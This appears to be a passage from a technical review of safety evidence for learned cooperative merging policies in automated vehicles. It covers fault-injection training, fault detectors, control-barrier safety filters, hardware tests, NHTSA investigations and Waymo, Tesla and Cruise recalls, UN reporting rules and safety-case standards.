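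All of these collision rates would be intolerable on a real road. At a rate of 11.3%, a commuter who merges 400 times a year would be in about 45 collisions. The researchers deliberately made the task hard, with varied starting speeds, strict spacing requirements and vehicles that accelerate differently, because faults hardly matter in an easy merge. The results therefore support comparisons between training methods but not estimates of accident rates on real roads.

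### What the detector caught

Shi and colleagues tested the detector separately on 69,456 judgements from 1,000 simulated merges.

| | Detector reported a fault | Detector reported no fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fault present | 9,296 | 412 |
| No fault present | 37 | 59,711 |

The method detected 95.8% of the faulty cases (its *recall*), and 99.6% of its alarms were correct. It also reduced the mean position error from 9.10 to 3.36 metres and the mean speed error from 3.46 to 1.45 metres per second.

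This correction would help a great deal in the original merging example. A car that is actually 36 metres back would appear at about 39 metres instead of 45, and the merging car would wait. The dangerous range of true gaps would shrink from 36–45 metres to roughly 42–45. However, the root mean square error after correction is 4.38 metres, well above the mean of 3.36, so the detector must have left some positions much further from their true values than others.

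The detector's alarms would also be less reliable on the road, where faults are rarer than in the test, as with the V2X detectors in the previous section. About 14% of the judgements in the test involved a fault. If only one in 10,000 did, nearly seven in eight alarms would be false. That may be tolerable if the policy treats the alarm as one input among many, but not if every alarm triggers a fallback.

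In two examples, the detector identifies a sudden fault sooner than a gradual one. In the first, vehicle 2 suddenly observes vehicle 3 six metres ahead of its previous course. The detector reports a fault at once and places vehicle 3 within 0.8 metres of its true position. In the second, the error starts at step 4 and grows at each step by 1 metre in position and 0.4 metres per second in speed. The detector shows no sign of a fault at first, then rates the observations as increasingly suspect as vehicle 3 seems to keep accelerating, and identifies the fault at step 7. By then the observed position is wrong by four metres, and the detector reduces this error to 1.4 metres.

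Three steps is a long time in these merges. In the collision described above, the impact came only two steps after the false observation, although a drifting error starts small. Recall also does not measure such delays. If a detector misses the first three steps of a ten-step fault, its recall on that fault is 70%, even if the vehicle made its decision during those three steps.

A real lidar can drift far more slowly than this. In the first section's example, the offset took several weeks to reach nine metres, whereas one of these simulated merges lasts about 18 steps. With such slow drift, the offset is already constant when the other car comes into view, so the car seems to move smoothly at the right speed but in the wrong place. A detector that relies on the history of observations then has very little evidence of the fault, even if it performs well on sudden jumps.

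### What the experiment left out

Shi and colleagues falsified only positions and speeds, not a neighbour's existence or lane, which they considered impossible or difficult to perturb. That assumption is doubtful for connected vehicles. In the motorway simulations by Mohammadisarab and colleagues, ordinary noise and satellite errors were enough to create ghost vehicles, and obstructed sensors missed real ones. When a vehicle is missing, the policy network receives a row of zeros, which in training always meant that the road was clear, rather than a slightly wrong number.

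Each vehicle also has exact values for its own position and speed. A faulty satellite receiver in the merging car could shift the car's estimate of its own position and, with it, the relative position of every neighbour it locates only by radio. These errors would all agree, so comparing neighbours wouldn't expose them.

A subtler limit comes from the generator's reward. The vehicles lose reward when they collide or drive slowly, and the generator gains equally from both. In one series of tests, Shi and colleagues took policies trained with random faults and trained a new generator against each.

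| Policy trained with random faults | Collisions, random faults | Collisions, generator's faults | Steps, random faults | Steps, generator's faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 21.2% | 18.4% | 17.39 | 18.45 |
| Without the detector | 14.4% | 10.6% | 17.55 | 18.90 |
| Full method | 12.9% | 13.3% | 17.54 | 18.86 |

In two of the three cases, the supposedly worst faults caused fewer collisions than random ones, because the generator received more reward for making the vehicles brake unnecessarily. A low collision rate under "adversarial" faults is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the adversary was optimized to cause collisions. Safety studies that repeat the experiment should reward the generator only for collisions or near misses, and report delays separately.

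### Checking the policy's choices

Training against faults makes dangerous actions rarer without ruling them out. Another approach is to let the policy propose whatever it likes and put a *safety filter* between the network and the pedals. Many such filters use a *control barrier function*, a number h calculated from the state x that is zero or positive when the situation is safe. The filter permits an action u only if

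dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. While h is large it may fall quickly, but as it approaches zero it must fall more and more slowly, and at zero it must stop falling. A vehicle that starts in the safe region and always satisfies the condition therefore stays there.

For a vehicle whose motion follows dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, engineers write the condition as

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

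The first term is the change in h that happens whatever the vehicle does, and the second is the change that its action causes. The filter chooses the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposes.

Suppose the merging car has joined the motorway at 30 metres per second, 48 metres behind a van doing 28. It should stay at least 1.5 seconds behind, so h = d − 1.5v, where d is the distance to the van and v is the car's own speed. Here h = 48 − 45 = 3 metres. If a is the car's acceleration and α(h) = 0.5h, the condition becomes

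(28 − 30) − 1.5a + 0.5 × 3 ≥ 0,

which gives a ≤ −0.33 m/s². If the policy wants to accelerate, the filter makes the car brake gently instead.

The filter is reliable only if its value for d is accurate. If a sensor fault adds nine metres to d, the filter calculates h = 12 and permits an acceleration of up to 2.67 m/s². The calculation is correct for that value of d, but the van is nine metres closer than that.

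The remedy is to require the condition to hold for every true state that could have produced the reading. If x̂ is the measured state and w is an error of at most ε, the condition becomes

min over all |w| ≤ ε of [L_f h(x̂ − w) + L_g h(x̂ − w)u + α(h(x̂ − w))] ≥ 0.

If only the distance to the van is uncertain, the filter simply subtracts ε from it. A margin of ten metres has these effects when the van is really 48 metres ahead:

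| Measured distance | Margin | Highest acceleration permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 48 m (correct) | None | −0.33 m/s² |
| 57 m (nine metres too long) | None | +2.67 m/s² |
| 57 m (nine metres too long) | 10 m | −0.67 m/s² |
| 48 m (correct) | 10 m | −3.67 m/s² |

The margin makes the faulty car safe, but it also makes cars without faults, which are nearly all cars, brake hard unnecessarily.

### From Safe-RMM to current filters

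*Spatial-Temporal-Aware Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2022) presented an early safety filter for groups of learning vehicles. The filter checked each possible action, such as changing lanes, against a barrier based on braking distances, and ordered an emergency stop if no action passed. The filter assumed that observations were correct.

Its successor, Safe-RMM, added the margin for bounded errors. In *Safety Guaranteed Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Control* (Zhang, Ahmad and colleagues, 2023), a learned policy chooses the manoeuvre, and a controller that plans a short way ahead carries it out subject to barrier conditions. The policy is never trained on false data. An additional critic estimates how bad the outcome could be if the observations were wrong, and steers the policy away from states where a small error would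 matter a lot.

Safe-RMM was tested in the driving simulator CARLA, at an intersection where human-driven cars ran a red light and on a motorway where a human-driven car braked suddenly. The tests added either random errors of up to three metres or persistent errors of roughly four to five metres to other vehicles' positions, with similar errors in speed. In each of eight settings, Safe-RMM completed 50 runs without a collision. By the 3/n rule, 50 runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 6%.

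Safe-RMM had no collisions even without the additional critic, so the controller probably prevented them. A learned policy with neither filter nor planning controller collided in 33 of 50 runs at the intersection even when its observations were perfect. An older filter without a margin for errors had collisions in three runs with perfect observations and in no more than two with any of the errors. The tests are therefore good evidence for filtering a learned policy but weak evidence for the margin, because errors of this size did not increase collisions even with a filter that ignored them.

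Researchers have since studied how to set the margin. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) shows that larger margins give stronger guarantees, but that excessive ones make the controls change sharply in response to tiny changes in the measured state. In *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025) adjust the margin while the vehicle is moving to make its driving less cautious, and demonstrate this on a tracked vehicle driving between obstacles.

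A margin can also leave the vehicle with no permitted action. Suppose the other car is almost level with the merging car, and the error is large enough that the other car could be slightly ahead or slightly behind. The merging car should brake if the other car is ahead and accelerate if it is behind, so a filter that only permits actions suited to every possible position may not permit any.

Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, found a compromise. Their filter assumes the worst case for the part of the condition that the vehicle can't influence, but uses the measured state for the effect of the vehicle's own action:

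min over possible states s of [L_f h(s) + α(h(s))] + L_g h(x̂)u ≥ 0.

The filter can then choose one way around an obstacle. This gives up part of the guarantee, since the action may work differently in the true state, but a further calculation can check afterwards whether the action was safe for all possible states. A network trained to replace the worst-case calculation is faster and less cautious but has no formal guarantee.

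In 1,000 simulated flights at the larger of two reported error levels, a quadrotor with a standard filter collided 17.7% of the time. With three filters that used other kinds of margin, it collided between 3.8% and 15.7% of the time, and with either new filter it never collided. The researchers then tried the learned version of the new filter on a four-legged robot that underestimated how far it had walked by up to 18%. They also shifted the robot's estimated position sideways by 15 centimetres. The standard filter kept the robot clear of obstacles in seven of ten trials, and the learned filter did so in all ten. This is encouraging, but a filter that failed once in every four or five trials would still have a reasonable chance of passing ten.

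All these methods need someone to supply ε, which makes them a poor fit for sensor faults. Rober and colleagues suggest deriving it from the known properties of the system that estimates the position, or from verification tools. For the merging car's lidar, the manufacturer might truthfully state an accuracy of ten centimetres, but that describes a working lidar. When the timing circuit fails, the error jumps to nine metres and the filter still allows for only ten centimetres. To protect against the fault, ε would have to cover the worst undetected failure, and the car would then brake as in the last row of the table whenever it had a van in front. No value of ε helps with a car that is missing from the list, because the filter has no distance to apply the margin to.

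### When no action is permitted

Even with perfect data, a filter can intervene too late. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) explains that most barrier conditions look only one step ahead. Suppose a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 50 km/h, and the condition lets the gap shrink by at most 20% in each 0.1-second step. The car covers 1.4 metres per step, so the condition requires no braking until the gap is about seven metres. Braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 16 metres to stop. By the time the filter intervenes, the car cannot brake hard enough to satisfy the condition.

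Their filter therefore permits an action only if all the vehicles could afterwards brake to a standstill along their routes without touching one another or leaving their lanes. Braking in this way is always permitted, so there is always at least one permitted action. Each vehicle does its own calculation from the positions, speeds and routes that the others broadcast, and each pair uses a fixed formula to share the spare distance between them.

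The researchers tested each of ten collision-prone learned policies on maps of a real roundabout and a real intersection, with 12 to 16 vehicles. Without a filter, the vehicles had 1.39 collisions per kilometre. With filters that checked only one step ahead, they had between 0.25 and 1.22, and every collision followed a step in which the filter had found no action that satisfied its condition. With the new filter, there were no collisions in 60 one-minute runs. It took about 13 of the 100 milliseconds available per step.

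This proof is much stronger evidence than a count of simulated merges, because it covers every policy and every traffic situation that meets its assumptions. The assumptions are that the vehicles move exactly as the model predicts, start in a state from which they can still avoid a collision, and all cooperate and exchange correct data by radio without loss or delay. The guarantee also applies only at the sampling instants, which are 0.1 seconds apart. Sensor faults and most of the radio problems in the previous section violate the assumption about data.

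A violation could be serious, because the filter enforces a minimum distance of only ten centimetres between vehicles. In a comparison with 1,264 recorded human drivers at the roundabout, the filtered policies cut the median travel time from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds, mainly by entering gaps that people would refuse. Humans were equally likely to enter or wait when the approaching car was 3.89 seconds away, and the policies when it was 1.39 seconds away. In one example, the circulating car was travelling at 8.8 metres per second. At that speed, it would cover about 12 metres in 1.39 seconds, and a nine-metre error would take up three-quarters of that distance. A ten-metre margin would make the filter safe against that error but would probably eliminate most of the time saved.

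The division of spare distance also depends on the data, because the proof requires both vehicles in a pair to calculate it from the same broadcast states. If one misses a message or misreads a position, each may stay within the share it calculated while the two shares add up to more than the available distance. One car's faulty data can therefore invalidate the guarantee for a neighbour whose own sensors are working correctly.

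A filter's safety condition can also improve the underlying policy when training penalises violations of it. *Beyond Safety Filtering* (Xu and Alrifaee, 2026) had already penalised violations of a barrier condition in this way. When Xu and colleagues used the newer condition, with a longer horizon, as the penalty, their unfiltered policies had only 0.05 collisions per kilometre on the training map. On a map not used in training, they had 0.59, so the filter was still necessary.

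### Tests with real vehicles

Few learned policies for groups of vehicles have been tested outside simulation. In *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab*, Beerwerth, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained policies in a simple simulation of an intersection, then tested them without further training on a larger map with motorway loops and ramps. They ran the tests in the same simulator, in a more realistic one (a "digital twin") and on real model cars at 1:18 scale.

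| Environment | Collisions between cars per 100 m driven |
|---|---|
| Simple simulation | 0.37 |
| Digital twin | 2.10 |
| Model cars | 4.49 |

Collisions roughly doubled from the digital twin to the model cars. This is the more informative comparison because both used the same controller to follow the planned path, whereas the simple simulation had none. At the speeds the model cars reached, 4.49 collisions per 100 metres means nearly two in each 18-second run with three cars. The results varied widely between the 27 runs, so the exact ratio is uncertain. The researchers had wanted to use more cars, but in trials with five, collisions were so frequent that someone had to keep putting the cars back.

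The cars had only ordinary sensor noise, motor delays and slightly late position data from an overhead camera, with no injected faults. If ordinary imperfections can double the collision rate, simulated results with deliberate faults, such as Shi and colleagues' 10.4%, could be much too optimistic for real cars.

Experiments of this kind often use external cameras, which almost entirely remove the problem of faulty sensors. *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025) describes hardware trials in which learned policies completed overtaking, intersection and on-ramp merging tasks while responding to another vehicle. A motion-capture system supplied the vehicles' positions 200 times a second. The trials are evidence that a learned policy can infer whether another driver intends to yield, but not that it could do so using a vehicle's onboard radar and cameras.

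*Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic* (2026) tested two or three real connected vehicles with lidar, radar, cameras and V2X radios among simulated human-driven ones on a test site, with five to twelve vehicles in total. The connected vehicles made decisions using game theory rather than a learned policy. The setup would still suit a test of learned merging with faulty observations, because the other car in the merge could be simulated. The tester could then misplace that car by exactly nine metres, delay it or delete it in the observations, and a bad decision by the real car would damage nothing.

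## Evidence from incidents, recalls and monitoring in service

Cars in daily use encounter faults and traffic that engineers did not think to include in simulators or track tests, so their crashes can reveal problems that nobody predicted. Much of the public evidence comes from the United States, where driverless taxis operate in several cities and NHTSA publishes files on its investigations and on manufacturers' recalls.

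### How American regulators learn about defects

American manufacturers certify their own cars against the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover matters such as brakes, lights and seat belts. NHTSA can check the certification afterwards. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, and told NHTSA that it had certified the cars. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that, on the same day, the agency opened an audit of the process and data behind that certification.

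The standards hardly cover perception. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed to drop the requirement for hand or foot brake controls in cars that no human will ever drive. The law firm Covington (2026) reports that these cars would still have to meet the same stopping distances, but that NHTSA treats whether a car brakes when it should as a separate question. The merging car could therefore pass every braking test with a rear lidar that overstates distances by nine metres.

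Such a lidar could still be a safety *defect*, in which case the manufacturer would have to recall the car even if the car met every standard. NHTSA investigates suspected defects in two stages, a preliminary evaluation and then an engineering analysis, and can order a recall if the manufacturer doesn't start one.

Many investigations begin with crash reports. Under NHTSA's Standing General Order, companies must report certain crashes that happen while an ADS is driving or within 30 seconds afterwards. The order also covers Level 2 systems, which steer and brake while a human supervises. NHTSA has since amended the order to reduce the burden on companies, which now report the most serious crashes within five days of learning about them, and other ADS crashes monthly if property damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

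In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation of the developer Avride after reviewing such reports and video footage. According to Covington, each crash involved changing lanes, responding to other vehicles in or entering the lane ahead, or responding to stationary objects. However, NHTSA is still correcting older reports in which companies misclassified an ADS as Level 2 or the reverse, and the order covers only crashes. If the merging car pulls into a 1.2-second gap because of its lidar and the driver behind brakes in time, the company does not have to report it, however often this happens.

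Federal guidance on automated driving dates from 2017, and NHTSA last supplemented it in 2020. In June 2026 the agency withdrew AV STEP, a voluntary national programme proposed under the previous administration. A month later it opened a public comment docket on its new voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs reports that NHTSA intends to publish drafts chapter by chapter and then combine them. Possible topics include safety cases, verification methods, data monitoring and fleet maintenance. Sensor failures would fit under any of these but don't have their own chapter.

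Congress could make some of this binding. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would direct NHTSA to write safety regulations for automated vehicles. The BUILD America 250 Act, which a House committee approved in May, would set safety and incident-reporting requirements for automated commercial vehicles such as lorries. Neither had become law when Covington reviewed them in mid-2026, and each will lapse if Congress has not passed it by early January 2027.

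California requires a permit as well. Under section 38750 of its Vehicle Code, an automated vehicle must alert its operator when it detects a failure of the automated technology, and must be able to stop completely if the operator doesn't take over. It must also save its sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. If the merging car crashed, those data would cover the whole merge, and investigators could check the lidar against the radar. But the car has to alert the operator only to failures it detects, and has to save the data only if there is a collision.

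### A fallback based on a wrong diagnosis

The best-known use of California's permit powers followed a collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her too. It detected the collision but classified it as a side impact, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres.

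Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles the following month and changed it so that a car would remain stationary after a similar collision. The sensors had registered the impact, and pulling out of traffic is a reasonable response to many side impacts. The harm occurred because the car misinterpreted the scene and then carried out this normal fallback. A test in which the car correctly recognised the collision would not have exposed the problem.

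The case also shows how much regulators depend on the company's account. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it judged that the company had misrepresented the safety of its vehicles. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA had left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

### Cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system, so a human driver remains responsible. In mid-2021 Tesla began to switch from cameras and radar to cameras alone, and added software to detect when the cameras' view was degraded. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare or airborne dust. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software did not detect the poor visibility, or warned the driver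 only immediately before impact. In some of them, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 in response to four crash reports under the Standing General Order. In March 2026 it moved the investigation to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to NHTSA (2026).

The alleged defect is that the car does not detect its cameras' poor view and warn the driver, not the poor view itself. This distinction is sensible because no camera works in all conditions, and a driver can compensate only after learning that the view is poor.

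Tesla started work on an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla later announced that it could eliminate the effect of glare by "direct photon counting", but in March 2026 NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed this or in which cars. Another update in 2024 changed the warning for degraded vision from red to yellow and removed its chime.

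In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). NHTSA asked how much time passes between an obscured area coming into view, the system recognising it, the warning and the switch-off. It also asked for the detection software's counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, and for the visibility conditions that the system cannot recognise. Those conditions are probably the most useful information requested, as they would be at approval. NHTSA also requested the material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla had until 12 August to reply.

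Nine crashes show that the failure happens, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. Calculating a crash rate also requires the distance driven, so NHTSA asked for monthly mileage with FSD switched on. Those figures would still not allow a comparison between FSD and human drivers in fog, because most of the miles were presumably driven in good visibility.

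Making the software more sensitive could cause unnecessary braking. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla what it had done to reduce false braking in poor visibility and whether this had increased the number of missed detections. On the day of the request, the agency closed a separate investigation, begun in 2022, into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency cited a low demonstrated hazard. This gives some support to Weast's view that unnecessary braking mostly affects comfort, at least in cars with a supervising driver, but it is weaker evidence about braking on a crowded motorway ramp.

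### Water, cones and school buses

Two of the 2026 recalls by Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, began with only a few incidents. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the first. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected the water and classified it as potentially impassable, but slowed down and kept going.

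The car's perception had worked, so engineers comparing its list of obstacles with the real scene would have found no error. The car failed in what it did next. A test of the whole car, in which the water is present and the car has to stop, would have predicted that failure.

Waymo responded the same day by restricting where and when its cars could drive, using weather information and changes to their maps. These restrictions are the same kind of remedy as forbidding the merging car to merge in low sun. They can be imposed quickly, but they rely on predicting where floods will occur. Four days later, Waymo decided to recall 3,791 driving systems. NHTSA noted that a final remedy was still under development and told Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

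The second recall, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), concerned motorway construction zones. On 11 and 19 April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. Waymo restricted motorway driving again and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 systems.

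Waymo attributed the behaviour to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. The first is a planning mistake and the second is a perception error, so an outsider can't use these 13 events to estimate how often perception fails. The seven cars on 18 May are also a good example of a systematic fault, because they had the same software and met similar conditions.

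The new software recognises construction zones better and gives them more priority. It also slows the car down when it detects that it may be in one. This last change is the most interesting for sensor faults, because the car doesn't have to confirm that it is in a construction zone before it slows down. The merging car could similarly wait for a longer gap whenever its lidar and radar disagreed, even if it could not determine which was wrong. Waymo began installing the update on 16 June and had finished by 29 June, much faster than it could have replaced a part in thousands of cars.

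An earlier Waymo recall resembles the flood case. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus with flashing lights drove on before the lights were off. They had responded to the bus at first, so failing to detect it at all can't explain why they drove on.

Neither NHTSA nor the companies attributed any of these events to a broken sensor. Serious sensor faults may be rare, or the cars may handle them well. Such faults are also hard to find afterwards. Video can show that a car drove into a flood, but a merge that is nine metres too tight looks like ordinary bad driving unless someone checks the lidar's measurements against another source.

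### What a low crash rate leaves open

In 2025, the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* published a peer-reviewed comparison by Waymo's researchers of the company's cars and human drivers. It covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver, in four cities, up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers in the same areas (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and 91% fewer intersection crashes in which an airbag deployed (76% to 98%). None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common with Waymo's cars.

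This is strong evidence that the cars were safer overall on the streets where they drove, even though the company evaluated its own fleet. It can't be used directly for the merging car, because the comparison covered only surface streets and so included no motorway merges.

An overall crash rate is insensitive to rare causes. Suppose a fleet has 50 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 200, a reduction of 75%. If lidars that overstated distances caused three of the 50, fixing every lidar would raise the reduction only to 76.5%. Chance alone could easily move the figure by several percentage points, so nobody would notice the lidar problem from the rate, and finding it would require investigating the cause of each crash.

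Suppose investigators did this for all 56.7 million miles and found no crash caused by a biased lidar. By the 3/n rule, the result would still be compatible with a rate as high as one such crash every 19 million miles. A small fleet would rarely have one at that rate, but a million private cars that each drove 10,000 miles a year could have about 530 annually.

The 3/n rule also assumes that events occur independently. This assumption can fail badly, as it did in the construction-zone recall, where seven incidents occurred on one day. A fleet can drive millions of miles without encountering the condition that triggers a systematic fault, and then many of its cars can encounter it on the same day.

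Maintenance also limits the comparison. Waymo owns all the vehicles in its recalls, so it can inspect and clean their sensors regularly. Private owners may drive for years with a dirty or badly repaired bumper. In NHTSA's sensor-degradation study, coatings on the radar disabled one car's emergency braking. A low crash rate for a taxi fleet is therefore weak evidence of how the same sensors would perform in a ten-year-old family car.

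### Which failures UN rules would make reportable

UN Regulation No. 185 places duties on manufacturers after approval as well as before it. Its provisions on *in-service monitoring and reporting* require the manufacturer to collect safety data from cars on the road and report certain events to the authority. The regulation is not yet in force, so there are no such reports yet. The drafters have been working on guidance about which events manufacturers must report.

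One category is system failures that compromise the driving task. The draft guidance listed the failure of an actuator, a part such as a brake or steering motor that carries out the ADS's commands. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a proposal revised in August 2026 replaced this with a "hardware failure that compromises the capability" of a feature to perform the entire driving task. The new wording is broader because it includes hardware other than actuators, such as lidar, but narrower because the failure must affect the car's ability to drive.

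| Event in the merging car | Actuator wording | Hardware wording |
|---|---|---|
| One of two steering motors fails and the other is sufficient | Reportable | Probably not reportable |
| The rear lidar dies and no other sensor can replace it | Not reportable | Reportable |
| The rear lidar dies and the radar takes over fully | Not reportable | Probably not reportable |
| The lidar overstates distances by nine metres | Not reportable | Reportable, if anyone finds out |
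| The camera misjudges a narrow city car | Not reportable | Not reportable, since no hardware has failed |

Other entries in the guidance could still cover some of these events. The proposal kept an entry on degraded computing capability and reworded one on the loss of redundancy or a reduction in a feature's ability to perform the entire driving task. The wording about redundancy matters most for the case in the third row of the table. If the manufacturer has to report only failures that affect the car's driving, the authority won't learn that backups are failing until both sensors fail in the same car. Requiring a report for every lost backup, however, may bring in thousands of reports about failed lidars in cars that kept driving safely. Monthly totals for each type of sensor would be a reasonable compromise, because they would show the authority if the rear lidar, for example, was failing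 ten times as often as the safety case assumed, without a separate report on each car.

In May 2026, SAE proposed a threshold for another category, performance issues that pose an unreasonable risk. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, a degradation or limitation would count only if an analysis of its frequency and severity showed that it posed such a risk within the ODD. This would spare authorities many trivial reports, but manufacturers often don't know how often a new problem occurs, and reports from the road are one of the main ways to find out.

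A further proposal, according to GlobalAutoRegs, includes "systematic or repeated deviations" among its examples of failures to meet the driving requirements. A sensible reading is that a single event counts as systematic if its cause is in software that every car shares. Waymo's flood recall followed a single event with an empty car. If a manufacturer had waited for a second event, that car might have had passengers in it.

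The drafters have also clarified when a failed fallback is reportable. One new example in the guidance is a car that does not reach a safe state in the way its safety case describes. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in July 2026 the drafters removed provisions on the choice of stopping place and postponed to the next phase the question of cases where that choice may have contributed to a collision. Until they settle this, a car could follow its documented fallback exactly, stop at the end of a ramp and be hit by a lorry without the manufacturer having to report the stopping place as a failure of the fallback, although the collision itself might still be reportable.

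### Indicators of danger before a crash

Crash data accumulate slowly, so authorities also want *safety performance indicators*, which measure how safely a system is operating. *Lagging* indicators count outcomes such as crashes and injuries. *Leading* indicators count possible precursors, such as near misses or short following distances.

In October 2026, the European Commission presented a test of several leading indicators, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. The test used data from SHRP2, an American study that recorded thousands of volunteers in their everyday driving, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes in the dataset. The indicators included distance headway, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead, and time to collision, which is that distance divided by the closing speed.

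The Commission used the *area under the curve* (AUC) to measure how well each indicator separated crashes from normal driving. The AUC is the probability that the indicator rates a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect indicator 1. Distance headway scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832.

Both scores are good, which shows that such a simple measurement works. However, the score depends on how long before the impact the researchers take the measurement, since the distance in every rear-end collision eventually falls to zero. The drivers were also human. An automated car may follow closely because it reacts faster, or it may keep a safe distance from every vehicle it has detected and crash into one it hasn't.

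Leading indicators such as time to collision can be seriously misleading when a sensor is faulty, because the car usually calculates them from its own sensor data. If a car joins a motorway at 20 metres per second and another car is 36 metres behind it doing 30, the gap closes at 10 metres per second and the true time to collision is 3.6 seconds. If a faulty lidar measures the gap as 45 metres, the merging car records 4.5 seconds. The nine-metre error makes the merge more dangerous but raises the recorded time to collision, so a fleet with this fault could look safer than one without it.

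To detect sensor faults, a manufacturer needs indicators that the faults don't distort. It could count how often the lidar and the radar disagree by more than five metres while both detect the same vehicle. It could also record how hard the drivers behind brake after a merge. A sensor that overstates every distance by nine metres would still measure this braking correctly, because the constant error cancels out when the car calculates changes in distance. If such a sensor recorded a 36-metre gap as 45 metres, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react would have to brake at about 2.4 m/s², rather than the 1.7 m/s² that the recorded gap would require. One merge would prove nothing, since drivers differ, but if followers regularly braked harder than the recorded gaps required over several hundred merges, the car would probably have a faulty sensor.

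## A safety case for a learned cooperative merging policy

Each kind of evidence described so far is incomplete, so a manufacturer has to combine several in a safety case. No standard explains how to do this for a policy that several connected cars have learned together. A manufacturer can still work out roughly what such a safety case would contain by using methods written for single vehicles and single trained components.

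### Claims, arguments and evidence

A *claim* is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the car detects a nine-metre lidar bias within 0.3 seconds". *Evidence* is a record that is relevant to the claim, such as the logs of 300 simulated merges with that bias. The *argument* is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, for example that the simulated merges resemble real ones closely enough for the result to apply on the road. Engineers split a broad claim ("the car merges safely") into narrower ones until they can support each with evidence. They often diagram the result in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for claims, reasoning, evidence and assumptions.

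Mistakes in a safety case are hardest to find in the argument. Anyone can count the merges in a log, but deciding whether a simulator is realistic enough takes judgement. Small doubts also add up, so if the case depends on six claims and an assessor is 95% sure of each, the assessor may be only 70% sure of the whole case. This happens when the six 5% doubts don't overlap.

### UL 4600, ISO/TS 5083 and AMLAS

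UL 4600 covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. UL (2023) published the current third edition in March 2023. It has long lists of "prompt elements", topics that the safety case has to address. Its scope includes inaccurate, incorrect, incomplete or misleading sensor data, as well as failures in communications and infrastructure. The biased lidar, the narrow city car and the false radio position therefore belong in the safety case, whether or not anything is broken. The standard covers radio attacks in less detail because UL leaves the details of information security to other standards and mainly requires a security plan.

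A manufacturer can exclude a condition from the ODD, but must argue that the exclusion doesn't create an unacceptable risk. In UL's example, a vehicle that doesn't operate in snow may still encounter snow that wasn't forecast, so the manufacturer has to show that the vehicle can stop in its lane and that this will happen rarely enough. If the merging car is designed not to merge in low sun, its manufacturer has to consider what happens when the sun comes out from behind a cloud while the car is halfway down the ramp.

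UL does not define how much risk is acceptable, and describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient. An independent assessor must check the safety case. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's main contributors, the assessor can work for the manufacturer and primarily audits whether the case is complete and traceable. An assessor who checked only for completeness and traceability could pass a case that relies on an unrealistic simulator.

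ISO/TS 5083 is a technical specification for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles. ISO published the first edition as *Road vehicles* (2025) and marked it for revision in December 2025. It covers the choice of a risk criterion, design, testing and monitoring on the road. It adapts its definition of a fault from ISO 26262 and relies on other standards for methods for handling faults and performance insufficiencies. In one of its example designs, the vehicle changes its tactical decisions as its capabilities change. With such a design, the merging car could wait for longer gaps after losing its rear lidar. Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026), in *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, recommend using UL 4600 to structure the claims and ISO/TS 5083 for design and validation.

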